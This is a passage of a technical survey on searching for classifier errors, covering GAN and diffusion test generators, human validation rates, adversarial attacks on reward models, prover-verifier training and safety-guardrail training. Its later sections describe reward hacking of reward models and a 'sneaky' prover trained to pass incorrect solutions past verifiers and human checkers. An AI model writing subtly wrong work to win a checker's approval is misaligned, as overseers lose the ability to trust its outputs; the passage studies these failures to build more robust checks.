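Song and colleagues trained a GAN together with an auxiliary classifier c, a network that learns to recognise the class of real and generated images. The generator earned a reward whenever c recognised the requested class, which tied its drawings to their intended labels. They then froze both networks and searched over z, the generator's list of m random numbers. To find an image of class y_source that f takes for y_target, they drew a random starting list z⁰ and used gradient descent on z to lower

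L = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)),

where g is the generator and f(y | x) is the probability that f gives to class y for image x.

The first term falls as f's confidence in the wrong class rises. The second penalises each number in z for moving more than ε from its random starting value. This keeps the search close to its start, where the generator probably still draws the requested class. It also makes the finds more varied, since without it every search for a given class might end at the same image. The third term uses c to check whether the image still shows y_source, on the hypothesis that c's mistakes have little to do with f's. On MNIST, the search worked without this term (λ₂ = 0). If f still does not choose the wrong class after 100 to 500 steps, depending on the dataset, the search starts again from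 a new z⁰.

The search covered MNIST, the house numbers of SVHN, and CelebA, whose celebrity photographs f classified as male or female. These tasks were chosen because crowd workers find them less ambiguous than, for example, labelling the small photographs of CIFAR-10, so the rates below may overstate how well the method works.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, then labelled each image. They could choose any class, or "N/A" if the image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. The majority vote counted as the true label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the dataset's label 99.6% of the time.

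For two MNIST classifiers with proven resistance to small perturbations, the workers confirmed the intended label for 86.6% and 88.8% of the generated images. The classifiers had already misclassified all of these images, so the figures are the share of apparent errors that were real. The rate varied widely between digits. For the first classifier, workers confirmed 96.8% of the 8s but only 48.3% of the 1s, so more than half of the apparent errors on 1s came from the generator. For classifiers with ordinary adversarial training, when the images targeted a particular wrong class, the rates were 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN and 91.1% on CelebA.

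All five workers chose the same label for only about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the dataset. Around half of these images would therefore fail the unanimity rule that Brown and colleagues proposed for their contest, even though most of them pass a majority vote.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to trust the intended label. A generator turns a short list of numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. For random linear maps with bounded, independent entries, they prove a bound on the average change per output that shrinks with fewer inputs and more outputs. If real networks behave similarly, a small change to z should change f's answer before it changes what the image shows. Song and colleagues call these assumptions strong, and the results for the 1s show that the argument can fail for a whole class.

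### Training the generator against the classifier

Dunn and colleagues instead train the generator's weights on the GAN loss and an attack loss, which is the classifier f's score for the intended label minus its highest score for any other class. To make f predict a particular wrong class t, they replace the attack loss with max_{c≠t} f(x)_c − f(x)_t.

To measure how far the two losses conflict, they scaled each loss's gradient to length one and took the dot product, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Its size would rarely exceed 0.001 for two random directions in a space with so many dimensions. The dot product drifted towards −1 when they trained a generator from scratch. At exactly −1, every small step that makes the images more deceptive also makes them less realistic.

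Dunn and colleagues combined three remedies. They first trained the generator for realism alone. Realistic images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, but images that fool f seem to exist close to almost any point in that space, so it makes sense to start with realistic images and look for errors nearby.

The second remedy was the combined loss, the product of s(GAN loss) and s(attack loss), where the flattening function s is

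s(l) = 1 + e^l if l ≤ 0, and s(l) = 2 + l otherwise.

Suppose the GAN loss is 0. If f is still right by a margin of 3, the attack loss is 3, and the combined gradient weights the realism gradient by 5 and the attack gradient by 2, a ratio of 2.5. Once f is wrong by a margin of 3, the weights are about 1.05 and 0.10, a ratio of about 10.

Even so, the attack gradient came to dominate. The share of images that f misclassified rose quickly to almost 100%, but the images looked unrealistic, and their true labels may have changed. The third remedy was therefore an attack rate, μ. Each training step used the combined loss with probability μ and the GAN loss alone otherwise. In the main experiments μ was 0.1, so about nine steps in ten trained the generator only to keep the images realistic.

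A fixed generator is better for someone who already has a suitable GAN and wants a few hundred cases. It needs no further training, and because its weights never change, it cannot gradually learn to draw the wrong class. But every image requires its own search of 100 to 500 steps, with forward and backward passes through both the generator and f. A fine-tuned generator produces each image in a single forward pass, which Dunn and colleagues put at 400 to 2,000 times faster. This matters when retraining f takes tens of thousands of images. Fine-tuning also suits repeated rounds, because the generator can adapt to each new version of f. In their retraining experiment, f soon became robust to the fixed-generator search but not to the fine-tuned generator.

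### How many of the errors were real

For their main test, Dunn and colleagues attacked one of the provably robust MNIST classifiers that Song and colleagues had used. They collected 100 judgements on Mechanical Turk for each combination of intended label and target. When the target was any wrong answer, people confirmed the intended label for 80% of the images that the classifier got wrong. Before fine-tuning, the same generator produced far fewer images that the classifier got wrong, and people confirmed the intended label for only 66% of those.

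Training the generator to deceive f probably made the generator's labels more reliable because it made real errors by f much more common among the generated images. Let a be the share of generated images that show the intended class but that f gets wrong, and let b be the share that fail to show the intended class and that f gives some other label. People will confirm a fraction a/(a + b) of the apparent errors. With a at 2% and b at 1%, that is 67%, close to the rate before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises a enormously, so the confirmed share can rise even if the generator makes more bad drawings.

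The confirmed share also falls as f improves. If better training cuts a from 2% to 0.5% and the generator doesn't change, people will confirm only a third of the apparent errors. The available evidence fits this. People confirmed 90% of the errors that Dunn and colleagues found in an ordinary classifier and 80% of those found in the robust one. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites an earlier experiment by Riccio and Tonella in which failure-inducing inputs were more likely to be invalid for a good classifier than for a poor one. A confirmed share measured in the first round of retraining therefore can't be used for later rounds.

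Fine-tuning had little effect on how real the images looked. Dunn and colleagues asked workers to pick out the one generated image among ten. The workers missed it 53% of the time before fine-tuning and about 50% after. They would have missed it 90% of the time if generated images were indistinguishable from real ones. Most of the shortfall in realism therefore came from the pretrained GAN.

### Why a proof of robustness does not help

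For 94.2% of the MNIST test images, the robust classifier f provably gives the correct answer even if every pixel changes by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes define a small box around each of those images. f's answer is provably constant inside the box, and it is correct because it matches the dataset's label for the image at the centre.

A newly generated digit lies outside these boxes. In the ten-digit check described earlier, even the closest match differed from its generated digit at one pixel by more than eight times the 0.1 limit. The generated digits differed from their nearest training images in at least 508 of the 784 pixels, whereas a typical few-pixel attack changes fewer than 40. Someone could run the same proof on the generated digit itself, but if f misclassifies that digit, the proof can only show that f misclassifies all its close neighbours too.

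Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *AI-GAN*, trained a generator that stays within such limits. It takes a real image and a target class and outputs a small change to add to the image. They assumed that the change preserves the label and did not have people check. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the classifiers assigned the changed images to the target class in more than 95% of attempts on average. The rate fell to between 10% and 24% against adversarially trained versions of the classifiers that were not used to train the generator, so defences of this kind do work against the perturbations they are designed for.

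Larger perturbations can also defeat such defences, but people notice them. When Song and colleagues raised the limit on a standard perturbation attack to 0.31 per pixel, the attack fooled one of the certified classifiers about as often as their generated images did. People asked to choose between an altered digit and a real one identified the altered digit 92.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the generated digits.

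### Diffusion models

GANs struggle with complex images. Dunn and colleagues fine-tuned BigGAN, a large pretrained GAN, against an ImageNet classifier f, and within 40 steps f misclassified over 99% of the generated images. But the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, typically fell from 70 to 12. They didn't have people check these labels, so nobody knows how many of the errors were real.

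Most recent work on ImageNet uses diffusion models instead. To build one, developers add noise to real images in many small steps and train a network to reverse those steps. The network can then turn pure noise into a new image, one step at a time. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam and Biagiola (2024) compared diffusion models with GANs and with variational autoencoders, an older and simpler kind of generator. Their study covered five classification tasks and 364 human evaluations. Autoencoders were good enough for MNIST, but on ImageNet diffusion models produced more valid images that the classifier got wrong.

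The most detailed recent comparison comes from Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*. Their method, HyNeA, leaves the diffusion model's weights fixed and attaches a trainable side network, which starts as a copy of parts of the model. The connecting layers begin with weights of zero, so at first the side network has no effect. For each test case, the search then works as follows:

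1. Generate an image of the requested class from random noise, and check that f recognises it.
2. Calculate a loss with two terms, one that falls as f moves towards a chosen wrong class and one that grows with the pixel distance from the first image.
3. Pass the gradient back through f and all the denoising steps, and update the side network.
4. Generate the image again, and stop once f's answer has changed.

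Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with two other methods on three ImageNet classifiers. Mimicry blends the internal codes of two images in StyleGAN, a type of GAN, and uses an evolutionary search to choose the blend. GIFTbench, the method from Maryam and Biagiola's benchmark, recombines the starting codes of a diffusion model and adds noise to them. For each classifier, each method produced ten images for each of ten classes, and people judged a sample. In the table, the failure rate is the share of images on which f's answer changed, and ranges cover the three classifiers.

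| | HyNeA | GIFTbench | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | Diffusion | Diffusion | StyleGAN |
| Failure rate | 100% | 100% | 82–95% |
| People judged the label kept | 79% | 46% | 29% |
| Realism, rated by people from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Queries to f per image | 17–25 | 282–700 | about 2,500 |
| Seconds per image | 64–98 | 190–213 | 109–121 |

The two diffusion methods have the same failure rate, and the StyleGAN method's is slightly lower. The methods differed more when people judged the images. More than half of GIFTbench's apparent failures, and about 70% of Mimicry's, were not clearly failures of f.

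A better image model cannot be the whole explanation, because GIFTbench also uses diffusion. Unlike the other two methods, HyNeA follows the gradient of f. It stops after a small change, so its images stay close to the starting images and mostly keep their labels, much as in a perturbation attack. But only f checked the starting images, so those labels are correct only if the diffusion model drew the requested class.

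The human evidence is thin. Twenty people gave valid answers, and each saw only one image per class and method. For GIFTbench, which supported just two of the ten classes, the 46% comes from four images. Agreement between the judges was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Several classes, such as the great white shark and the tiger shark, are also hard for a lay person to tell apart, so someone who sees a shark of any kind may well say the label is intact.

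The method also lacks the main advantage of a fine-tuned GAN, because it trains a new side network for every image. Dunn and colleagues added 80,000 images to the training data in each round of their retraining experiment. HyNeA takes 64 to 98 seconds per image on the hardware Weissl and colleagues used, so making that many would take 1,400 to 2,200 hours. Weissl and colleagues leave retraining to future work.

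Other projects use language to control the images. *RBT4DNN* (2025) uses the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev to generate tests from written requirements, so developers can choose which situations to test. This is hard to do with a GAN's random numbers. The validation was weaker because the co-authors themselves judged random samples of the images.

*DILLEMA* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a language model to edit existing ImageNet photographs while preserving their labels. Among 300 edited images, people found only one that had lost its label. In a separate check of 100 edited images that ResNet18, a standard classifier, had misclassified, people considered only 82.7% valid. The two checks may not have used exactly the same questions, but the base-rate argument predicts such a gap. Selecting the images on which f disagrees with the intended label also selects most of the generator's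 mistakes, even when those are very rare overall.

### How hard to push

All these methods have a setting that trades realism against the failure rate. The setting is how far z may move from its starting point for a fixed GAN, the attack rate for a fine-tuned GAN, and mainly the learning rate for HyNeA. Very low learning rates took up to 20 minutes per image, while high ones were faster but visibly damaged the images.

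More realism does not always mean fewer useful failures. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this with StyleGAN2, which converts its random numbers into an internal code w before drawing. They pulled each code towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, and lower values give more typical, less varied images. The search then blended in features of a rival class until f's output changed, and two people judged 25 of the resulting images at each setting. On MNIST, the number of valid images rose from 11 at ψ = 1 to 20 at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 17 at ψ = 0.5. With only 25 images per setting, the difference between 20 and 17 could easily be due to chance. The search also needed fewer starting codes per valid failure at 0.6 than at 1, about 23 instead of 46. But the valid images were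 less varied, and the average perceptual distance between them fell from 0.194 to 0.152.

Merabishvili and colleagues recommend an adaptive version that lowers ψ separately for each image, and only as far as necessary. People judged 25 images from each version. They confirmed 15 valid failures from the adaptive version, which used 161 starting codes, and 20 from the version with ψ fixed at 0.6, which used 455. The adaptive version saves computing time and gives more varied images. The fixed setting produced more valid failures for the same number of judgements, although Merabishvili and colleagues describe the adaptive version as minimising human effort.

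The search should therefore maximise confirmed errors, per image generated if computing is the bottleneck or per image judged if human labelling is. Suppose a gentle setting makes f disagree with the intended label on 50% of images, and people confirm 90% of those disagreements. A harsher setting raises the disagreement rate to 95% but lowers the confirmation rate to 40%. It produces almost twice as many disagreements but only 38 confirmed errors per 100 images generated, compared with 45 for the gentle setting, and people have to judge 95 images instead of 50 to find them.

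If people start to give the same answer as f, the generator has begun to change the true class. For example, if the generator was supposed to draw a 3, but f classifies the image as an 8 and most people also answer "8", then f is right and the generator has learned to draw 8s when it should draw 3s. Votes for "N/A" indicate instead that the images have become unrecognisable. Song and colleagues' form can distinguish these cases because it has a button for every class, unlike the yes-or-no question used by Merabishvili and colleagues or the yes, no or unsure options used by Weissl and colleagues.

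Between human checks, other classifiers can provide a cheaper way to detect when the generator has changed an image's class. Song and colleagues took MNIST images that people had confirmed as errors of one robust classifier and showed them to five others, which each labelled between 77% and 95% of them correctly. In that experiment, the other classifiers mostly did not share the robust classifier's errors. If several independently trained classifiers begin to give the same label as f instead of the intended one, the generator has more likely changed the class, and it is time to lower the attack rate and ask people again.

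## Searching with language models for errors in reward models and safety classifiers

Reward models and safety classifiers take text as input, so the image searches cannot be applied to them directly. Those searches change pixels slightly in whatever direction raises the classifier's error, but words cannot be changed by such small amounts, since no word lies 0.1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". The classifier f still has a gradient, but the gradient cannot pass back through the generator's choice of whole words.

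Most text generators are therefore language models that learn by reinforcement learning. The generator writes several complete answers to a prompt, each answer earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Bukharin and colleagues, whose search for errors in reward models is called Adv-RM, use a version known as RLOO. For k answers to a prompt x, it estimates the gradient as

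ĝ = (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where rᵢ is the reward of answer yᵢ, r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other answers, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the generator writes yᵢ. If four answers earn 5, 1, 1 and 1, the first gets a weight of 4 and the others get −1.33 each. If all four earn the same, every weight is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. The estimate needs f's scores but not its weights, so it also works on a model that only answers queries.

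GANs can also generate text, but they tend to repeat a few outputs or drift away from the class they should produce. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) generates hateful messages to add to the training data of hate-speech classifiers. Its generator alternates between moving away from neutral sentences and moving towards realistic ones, because the two losses change size during training, which makes a fixed weighting hard to tune.

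They measured the result with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged messages that are hateful and R is the share of hateful messages that get flagged. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average F1 for hate rose from 44.0 to 46.7 with one classifier and from 46.4 to 48.4 with another. But the generator gets no information about the final classifier's errors, so the method adds variety without searching for disagreement.

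Li and colleagues avoided asking large language models for hateful text because these models often refuse or write something bland. When they did try it with GPT-4.1, adding the resulting data lowered the first classifier's F1 to 42.7. Developers who want a language model to search for harmful text therefore tend to start from an "uncensored" one.

### When a program can check the answer

For school mathematics, the reference labeller o can be a program that compares a solution's final answer with the known one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used such a program to train a verifier, a small language model that scores solutions, against a prover, a larger model that writes them. They mainly wanted to make the prover's solutions easier for people to check, but the verifier's training is also a search for solutions on which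 it and o disagree. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles. The "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Each round has two steps:

1. Train a verifier from its original weights on solutions from the base prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
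2. Freeze the verifier and train the prover, also from its original weights, until its incorrect sneaky solutions score as highly as its correct helpful ones.

Only the mixture of training solutions changes between rounds. It includes solutions from earlier provers, so each round replays them. The prover and the verifier train on separate halves of the problems.

The choice of reward affected how well the training worked. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of its batch. In the version that worked best, a solution with V′ above zero received V′ if its correctness suited the role and −V′ if it did not, and any other solution received −1. A second version put correctness first, giving the verifier's score when correctness suited the role and −2 otherwise. With that reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, so the verifier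 was not steadily improving. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles' solutions quickly came to differ in writing style, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning anything about correctness. Any classifier that trains on a generator's output could learn the same shortcut.

To test the verifiers, they trained new provers only for the sneaky role, using both of these rewards and a third given only for a high verifier score. The attacks generally needed more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of them kept succeeding until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover of equal size can more easily simulate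 the verifier's mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues call these tests "far from complete". The tests are still more informative than a single attack with a yes-or-no result, because the attackers pursued different rewards and the number of steps shows how hard each search was.

The incorrect solutions also became subtler. In a pilot study, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the sneaky prover's later work less accurately than its early work, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws. If people had supplied the labels, the search would have moved towards the solutions they label least accurately. The checker avoids this problem but tests only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step counts as correct. Bukharin and colleagues note that the method applies only to tasks with a rule-based checker, which excludes most of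 what people ask chatbots to do.

### A second reward model in place of people

A reward model R gives a score R(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. It learns from pairs in which people preferred one answer, y_w, to another, y_l, by minimising

−log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the ranking counts, so an error is a pair that the model and people put in opposite orders. Finding such a pair normally takes human judgement, as in the 2016 proposal for adversarial reward functions. Adv-RM uses a second reward model instead.

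Let R₁ be the reward model under attack and R₂ the second one, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let T(x) be the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to x, meaning answers from the chatbot that the generator started as. The generator's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

The constant C keeps the second reward below the first. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the second model's score counts far more than the target's.

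The large λ stops the search from finding answers that both models score highly. Suppose one answer scores 4 from R₁ and 1 from R₂, while another scores 0.5 and −2. A plain difference favours the first answer, by 3 to 2.5, even though both models score it above average and disagree only on how good it is. With λ = 10, the first answer gets a reward of −6 and the second gets 20.5. The threshold stops the generator from writing text so bad that both models give it low scores. Below the threshold, the reward still rises with R₁, which guides the generator towards answers that R₁ scores highly before it has found any disagreement.

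The ablation results fit this account. In a test with a known "gold" labeller, the full method succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts. An answer counted as a success if R₁ scored it above average and the gold labeller scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Weighting the two models equally cut the success rate to 16.4%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

After the search, a filter keeps only answers that pass the threshold and have an R₁ − λR₂ value more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. The cut-off is this high because disagreement between reward models is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is large. Skipping the filter lowered the strict success rate to 73.3%.

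Each surviving answer then becomes the rejected half of a new training pair. The preferred half is an ordinary answer to the same prompt. R₁ scores it above the average for ordinary answers but below the adversarial answer. Nobody checks the pairs, and Bukharin and colleagues argue that the attack succeeds often enough to make human labels unnecessary.

### How often people agreed

They tested this on three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Four people, who did not know which attack had produced which answers, judged 50 pairs per method. Two language models also judged pairs from 128 prompts. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the reward model and the judge ranked in opposite orders.

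| Reward model | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Synonym swaps, people | Over-long training, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 | 13 | 24 |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 | 18 |

"Over-long training" means training a chatbot against the reward model well past the point of best performance, then using its answers as attacks. When people judged the results, Adv-RM did much better than both alternatives. It also found a different weakness in each reward model. Skywork gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others.

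For two of the three models, human judges left about a fifth of the errors unconfirmed. Some of these may have been ties, since the judges could also call the answers equally good, but a training pair that marks one of two equally good answers as worse is still mislabelled. Language-model judges are not a safe substitute for people. On Llama-Nemotron, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the pairs, compared with 83% for people, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also work on such judges.

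In the retraining experiments, the researchers used smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs produced reward models that trained worse chatbots, probably because the attacks resembled one another and the reward models overfitted to them.

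The retrained reward model also delayed reward hacking. A chatbot trained against it kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. In the test with a gold labeller, the chatbot's peak quality was only slightly higher. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3 to 84.0. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

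### What the attack cannot reach

The attack's failure after two rounds is weak evidence that the reward model has few errors left. The generator starts as an ordinary chatbot, and training can only reinforce answers that it occasionally writes. If it produces a certain kind of faulty answer once in a million attempts, training with four answers per prompt will almost certainly never reward it.

Errors that both reward models share are a more serious problem. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses them. The large λ also makes the search avoid them. Suppose both models overrate confident answers that contain a false claim, giving them a score of 3. With λ = 10, such an answer earns 3 − 30 = −27, so training pushes the generator away from it.

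Mistakes by the second model, R₂, can also make R₁ worse. If R₂ underrates good answers in an unusual format, the search can find those answers and label them as rejected. Retraining on those labels then gives R₁ the same mistake. Adv-RM's measure counts this as progress because the two models now disagree less.

As with image classifiers, the share of pairs that come from R₂'s mistakes probably grows each round, because R₁ loses its real errors while R₂'s mistakes remain. The filter doesn't remove these pairs, because it uses the same two scores as the search. A developer could have people judge a sample of the pairs in every round, since the confirmation rates above come from a single attack on models that had not been attacked this way before.

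The chatbot could be trained for longer before its answers got worse, which is better evidence that the retrained model is harder to exploit in general. A chatbot learning to raise its reward also searches for errors in the reward model, but R₂ plays no part in the chatbot's training, so the chatbot can exploit errors that the two models share. However, other models judged the chatbot's answers, and one of them was the 70-billion-parameter reward model that Adv-RM had attacked successfully.

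### Safety classifiers and inherited labels

A safety classifier, or guardrail, screens messages sent to or from a chatbot. For these classifiers, researchers usually rely on the intended label, "safe" or "unsafe".

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an uncensored language model as the generator. Given labelled examples, the generator writes eight new versions of each in a chosen language, and each version keeps the label of its original. The versions that the classifier f gets wrong are added to the training data, and the generator learns to write more like those and fewer like the ones f gets right. Then f is retrained from scratch. The resulting classifier, DuoGuard, has only 0.5 billion parameters.

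They also prove that an idealised form of this process converges to an equilibrium, in which neither the generator nor f can do better by changing alone. The generator earns more as f gives the inherited label y a lower probability, minus β times its divergence from a reference generator. Its best response to a given f is to produce a text x̃ with probability proportional to

p_ref(x̃) · p_f(y | x̃)^(−1/β),

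where p_ref is the reference generator's probability of writing x̃ and p_f(y | x̃) is the probability that f gives to y. Suppose the reference generator writes two texts equally often, and f gives the inherited label a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. With β = 1, the generator writes the second text nine times as often as the first, and with β = 0.5, 81 times as often.

A text that the reference generator would never write still has a probability of zero, however badly f would classify it. The theorem also treats every inherited label as correct. At equilibrium, f is therefore the best response to this generator and its labels, but it may still disagree with people on many texts.

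DuoGuard's average F1 on six English benchmarks was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, a classifier 16 times its size. More than half of the lead came from one benchmark, RTP-LX, where the scores were 91.7 and 48.5. DuoGuard scored lower than LlamaGuard3 on two others, OpenAI Moderation (70.8 against 79.0) and XSTest (82.3 against 88.4). XSTest includes many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so too many false alarms lower a classifier's score there. Deng and colleagues give false alarms as one reason for their method, but their main results report only F1, which does not separate false alarms from missed harm.

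The comparison with LlamaGuard3 doesn't isolate the effect of the search either, because the two classifiers were trained on different data. A better comparison is with DuoGuard's classifier before any generated text was added. The first round brought substantial gains in French, and especially in Spanish and German. But English made up 81% of the original data and only 13% of the first round's generated texts. Some of the gain may come from having more text in the other languages, which ordinary translation could also supply.

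### When the generator breaks its own labels

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, show how inherited labels can fail. They first trained a 300-million-parameter classifier on existing data. To find hard examples, they discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable labelling errors, then kept the remaining examples with above-average loss. They fine-tuned a generator on these and trained the classifier on 10,000 of the generated texts. They then trained the generator further by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's loss as the reward.

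The table gives the results on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot prompts. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the classifier ranks prompts across all cut-offs, whereas F1 depends on one cut-off.

| Classifier's training data | F1 | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned existing data | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Plus texts from the fine-tuned generator | 57.2 | 78.3 |
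| Plus texts after one stage of reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| Plus texts after two stages | 47.0 | 69.4 |

The fine-tuned generator improved the ranking but lowered F1, so a new cut-off might have recovered the lost F1. After two stages of reinforcement learning, the ranking was also worse, so a new cut-off would probably not have been enough.

When Ilin and colleagues read the generated texts, they found that the generator had been writing unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and the reverse. The reward encourages this because it is highest when f is right and the intended label is wrong. If the intended label is "safe" and the generator writes a plainly dangerous prompt, f might give "safe" a probability of 0.001, for a reward of −log 0.001 = 6.9. If it writes a harmless prompt that is hard for f to classify, the probability might be 0.4, for a reward of only 0.9.

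Deng and colleagues use the same reward formula, so their generator has the same incentive. They try to limit its effect by starting from a labelled original, using separate instructions for safe and unsafe texts, and filtering the results. Ilin and colleagues also found that generators collapsed under less constrained forms of reinforcement learning, producing repetitive code comments or long strings of "and".

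Their gains came from the steps before reinforcement learning. Texts from the fine-tuned generator raised F1 from 59.5 to 61.5 on OpenAI Moderation, from 81.8 to 84.8 on WildGuard and from 83.9 to 87.4 on HarmBench. HarmBench contains no safe prompts, so its F1 score does not measure false alarms, and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100.

On ToxicChat, a simple filter improved the classifier much more than making the generated texts harder did. In a separate experiment, they kept only generated texts whose internal representations were close to those of real examples of the same class. This raised F1 to 77, from 55 with a million unfiltered texts.

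### Rewarding realism alone

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes a system designed to generate realistic rule violations. The researchers, at the bank JPMorgan Chase, wanted guardrails for two internal tools, one to catch off-topic questions and one to catch prompt injections, which are messages that try to override a system's instructions. They had real harmless queries but few real violations, so they used a language model to generate violations from a written definition of the rule. A second model, the discriminator, receives one real and one generated query and must identify the generated one and explain its choice. A third model then rewrites the generator's instructions to remove the features that gave generated queries away and strengthen those that led the discriminator to make mistakes.

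The discriminator is meant to tell generated queries from real ones, not to judge whether a query breaks the rule. But every generated query is meant to be a violation and every real one is harmless, so the discriminator can succeed by detecting harm. When Lakara and colleagues let the system improve the discriminator's instructions too, the instructions changed from describing an expert in data validation to describing an expert in content safety, so the researchers kept the discriminator fixed.

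Even with a fixed discriminator, the generator could make its queries more realistic by making them harmless. The discriminator does not check for violations, so these queries would enter the training data with the wrong label. The search also does not use the final guardrail, a model with 1 billion parameters, so Fence does not look for that guardrail's errors. Its results show the value of more realistic training data.

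On real test queries labelled by humans, the guardrail's macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries) was 66 for off-topic questions and 92 for prompt injections. The same model scored 45 and 86 when it trained on queries that the generator produced in one pass, without feedback. The test sets were small, with 200 and 581 queries.

Lakara and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, but we can estimate them from their other figures. The prompt-injection guardrail was 95% accurate on 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries, which is about 29 errors. Even if all of these were false alarms, it flagged at most about 7% of the safe queries, allowing for rounding. The off-topic guardrail was 76% accurate on 154 safe and 46 off-topic queries, slightly below the 77% it would have scored by letting every query through. Its accuracy and macro F1 together imply that it flagged about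 15% of the safe queries and missed about half of the off-topic ones.

Large gains are also possible without an adaptive generator. *SingGuard-NSFA* (SingGuard Team, 2026) trained four guardrails for AI agents on text from a four-stage pipeline that used 74 language models. All four reached an F1 of at least 94 on the team's own benchmarks, and the largest scored 91.3 on queries adapted from other groups' benchmarks. Seven language models labelled the test queries by majority vote, so these scores measure agreement with other models more than with people. Because 2,315 of the 3,435 adapted queries are unsafe, a guardrail that flagged every one of them would have an F1 of about 81.

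## Labelling the cases the generator finds

In 1992, Lang and Baum tried to train a neural network to read handwritten digits by having the learning algorithm generate images for people to label. A typical image was something like a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7". *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis et al., 1997) reports that people's answers were very inconsistent and that the attempt failed as a result.

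The method had worked well two years earlier, when a network supplied the labels. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang tried to copy a target network made of threshold units, each of which splits the input space along a flat boundary. If the target labels one example positive and another negative, at least one of these boundaries must cross the line between them. The algorithm locates the crossing by bisection, using the target's label for each midpoint. Once it has located as many points on the boundary as the input has dimensions, it can solve for the unit's weights. With targets of 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, the algorithm found at least 197 of the units in each of five trials, and the copies labelled at least 98% of inputs correctly.

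The midpoint between two inputs may not look like anything recognizable, but a target network still labels it, and gives the same label every time. People can't do that, and bisection makes their task harder with each question, because each new midpoint lies closer to the boundary. A wrong answer sends the search into the half that does not contain the boundary, and every later question stays there. If people answered each question correctly 90% of the time, only 35% of ten-question searches would be free of errors.

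Generators have improved since 1992, but a search still pushes them towards inputs for which two labels are both plausible. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023) describes a 2017 attempt by Zhu and Bento to have experts label uncertain images from a GAN, many of which did not belong to any distinguishable class.

### Why the search collects the labeller's mistakes

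The base-rate problem with intended labels applies to any labeller, even a careful person. When f is usually right, a small share of wrong labels produces many false failures.

Suppose a search returns 1,000 candidate images from two classes, and f misclassifies 50 of them. A labeller who errs on 3% of images at random will catch 48.5 of the 50 on average, but will also mislabel 28.5 of the 950 images that f gets right, and each of those will be recorded as a failure. As a result, only 63% of the 77 recorded failures are real.

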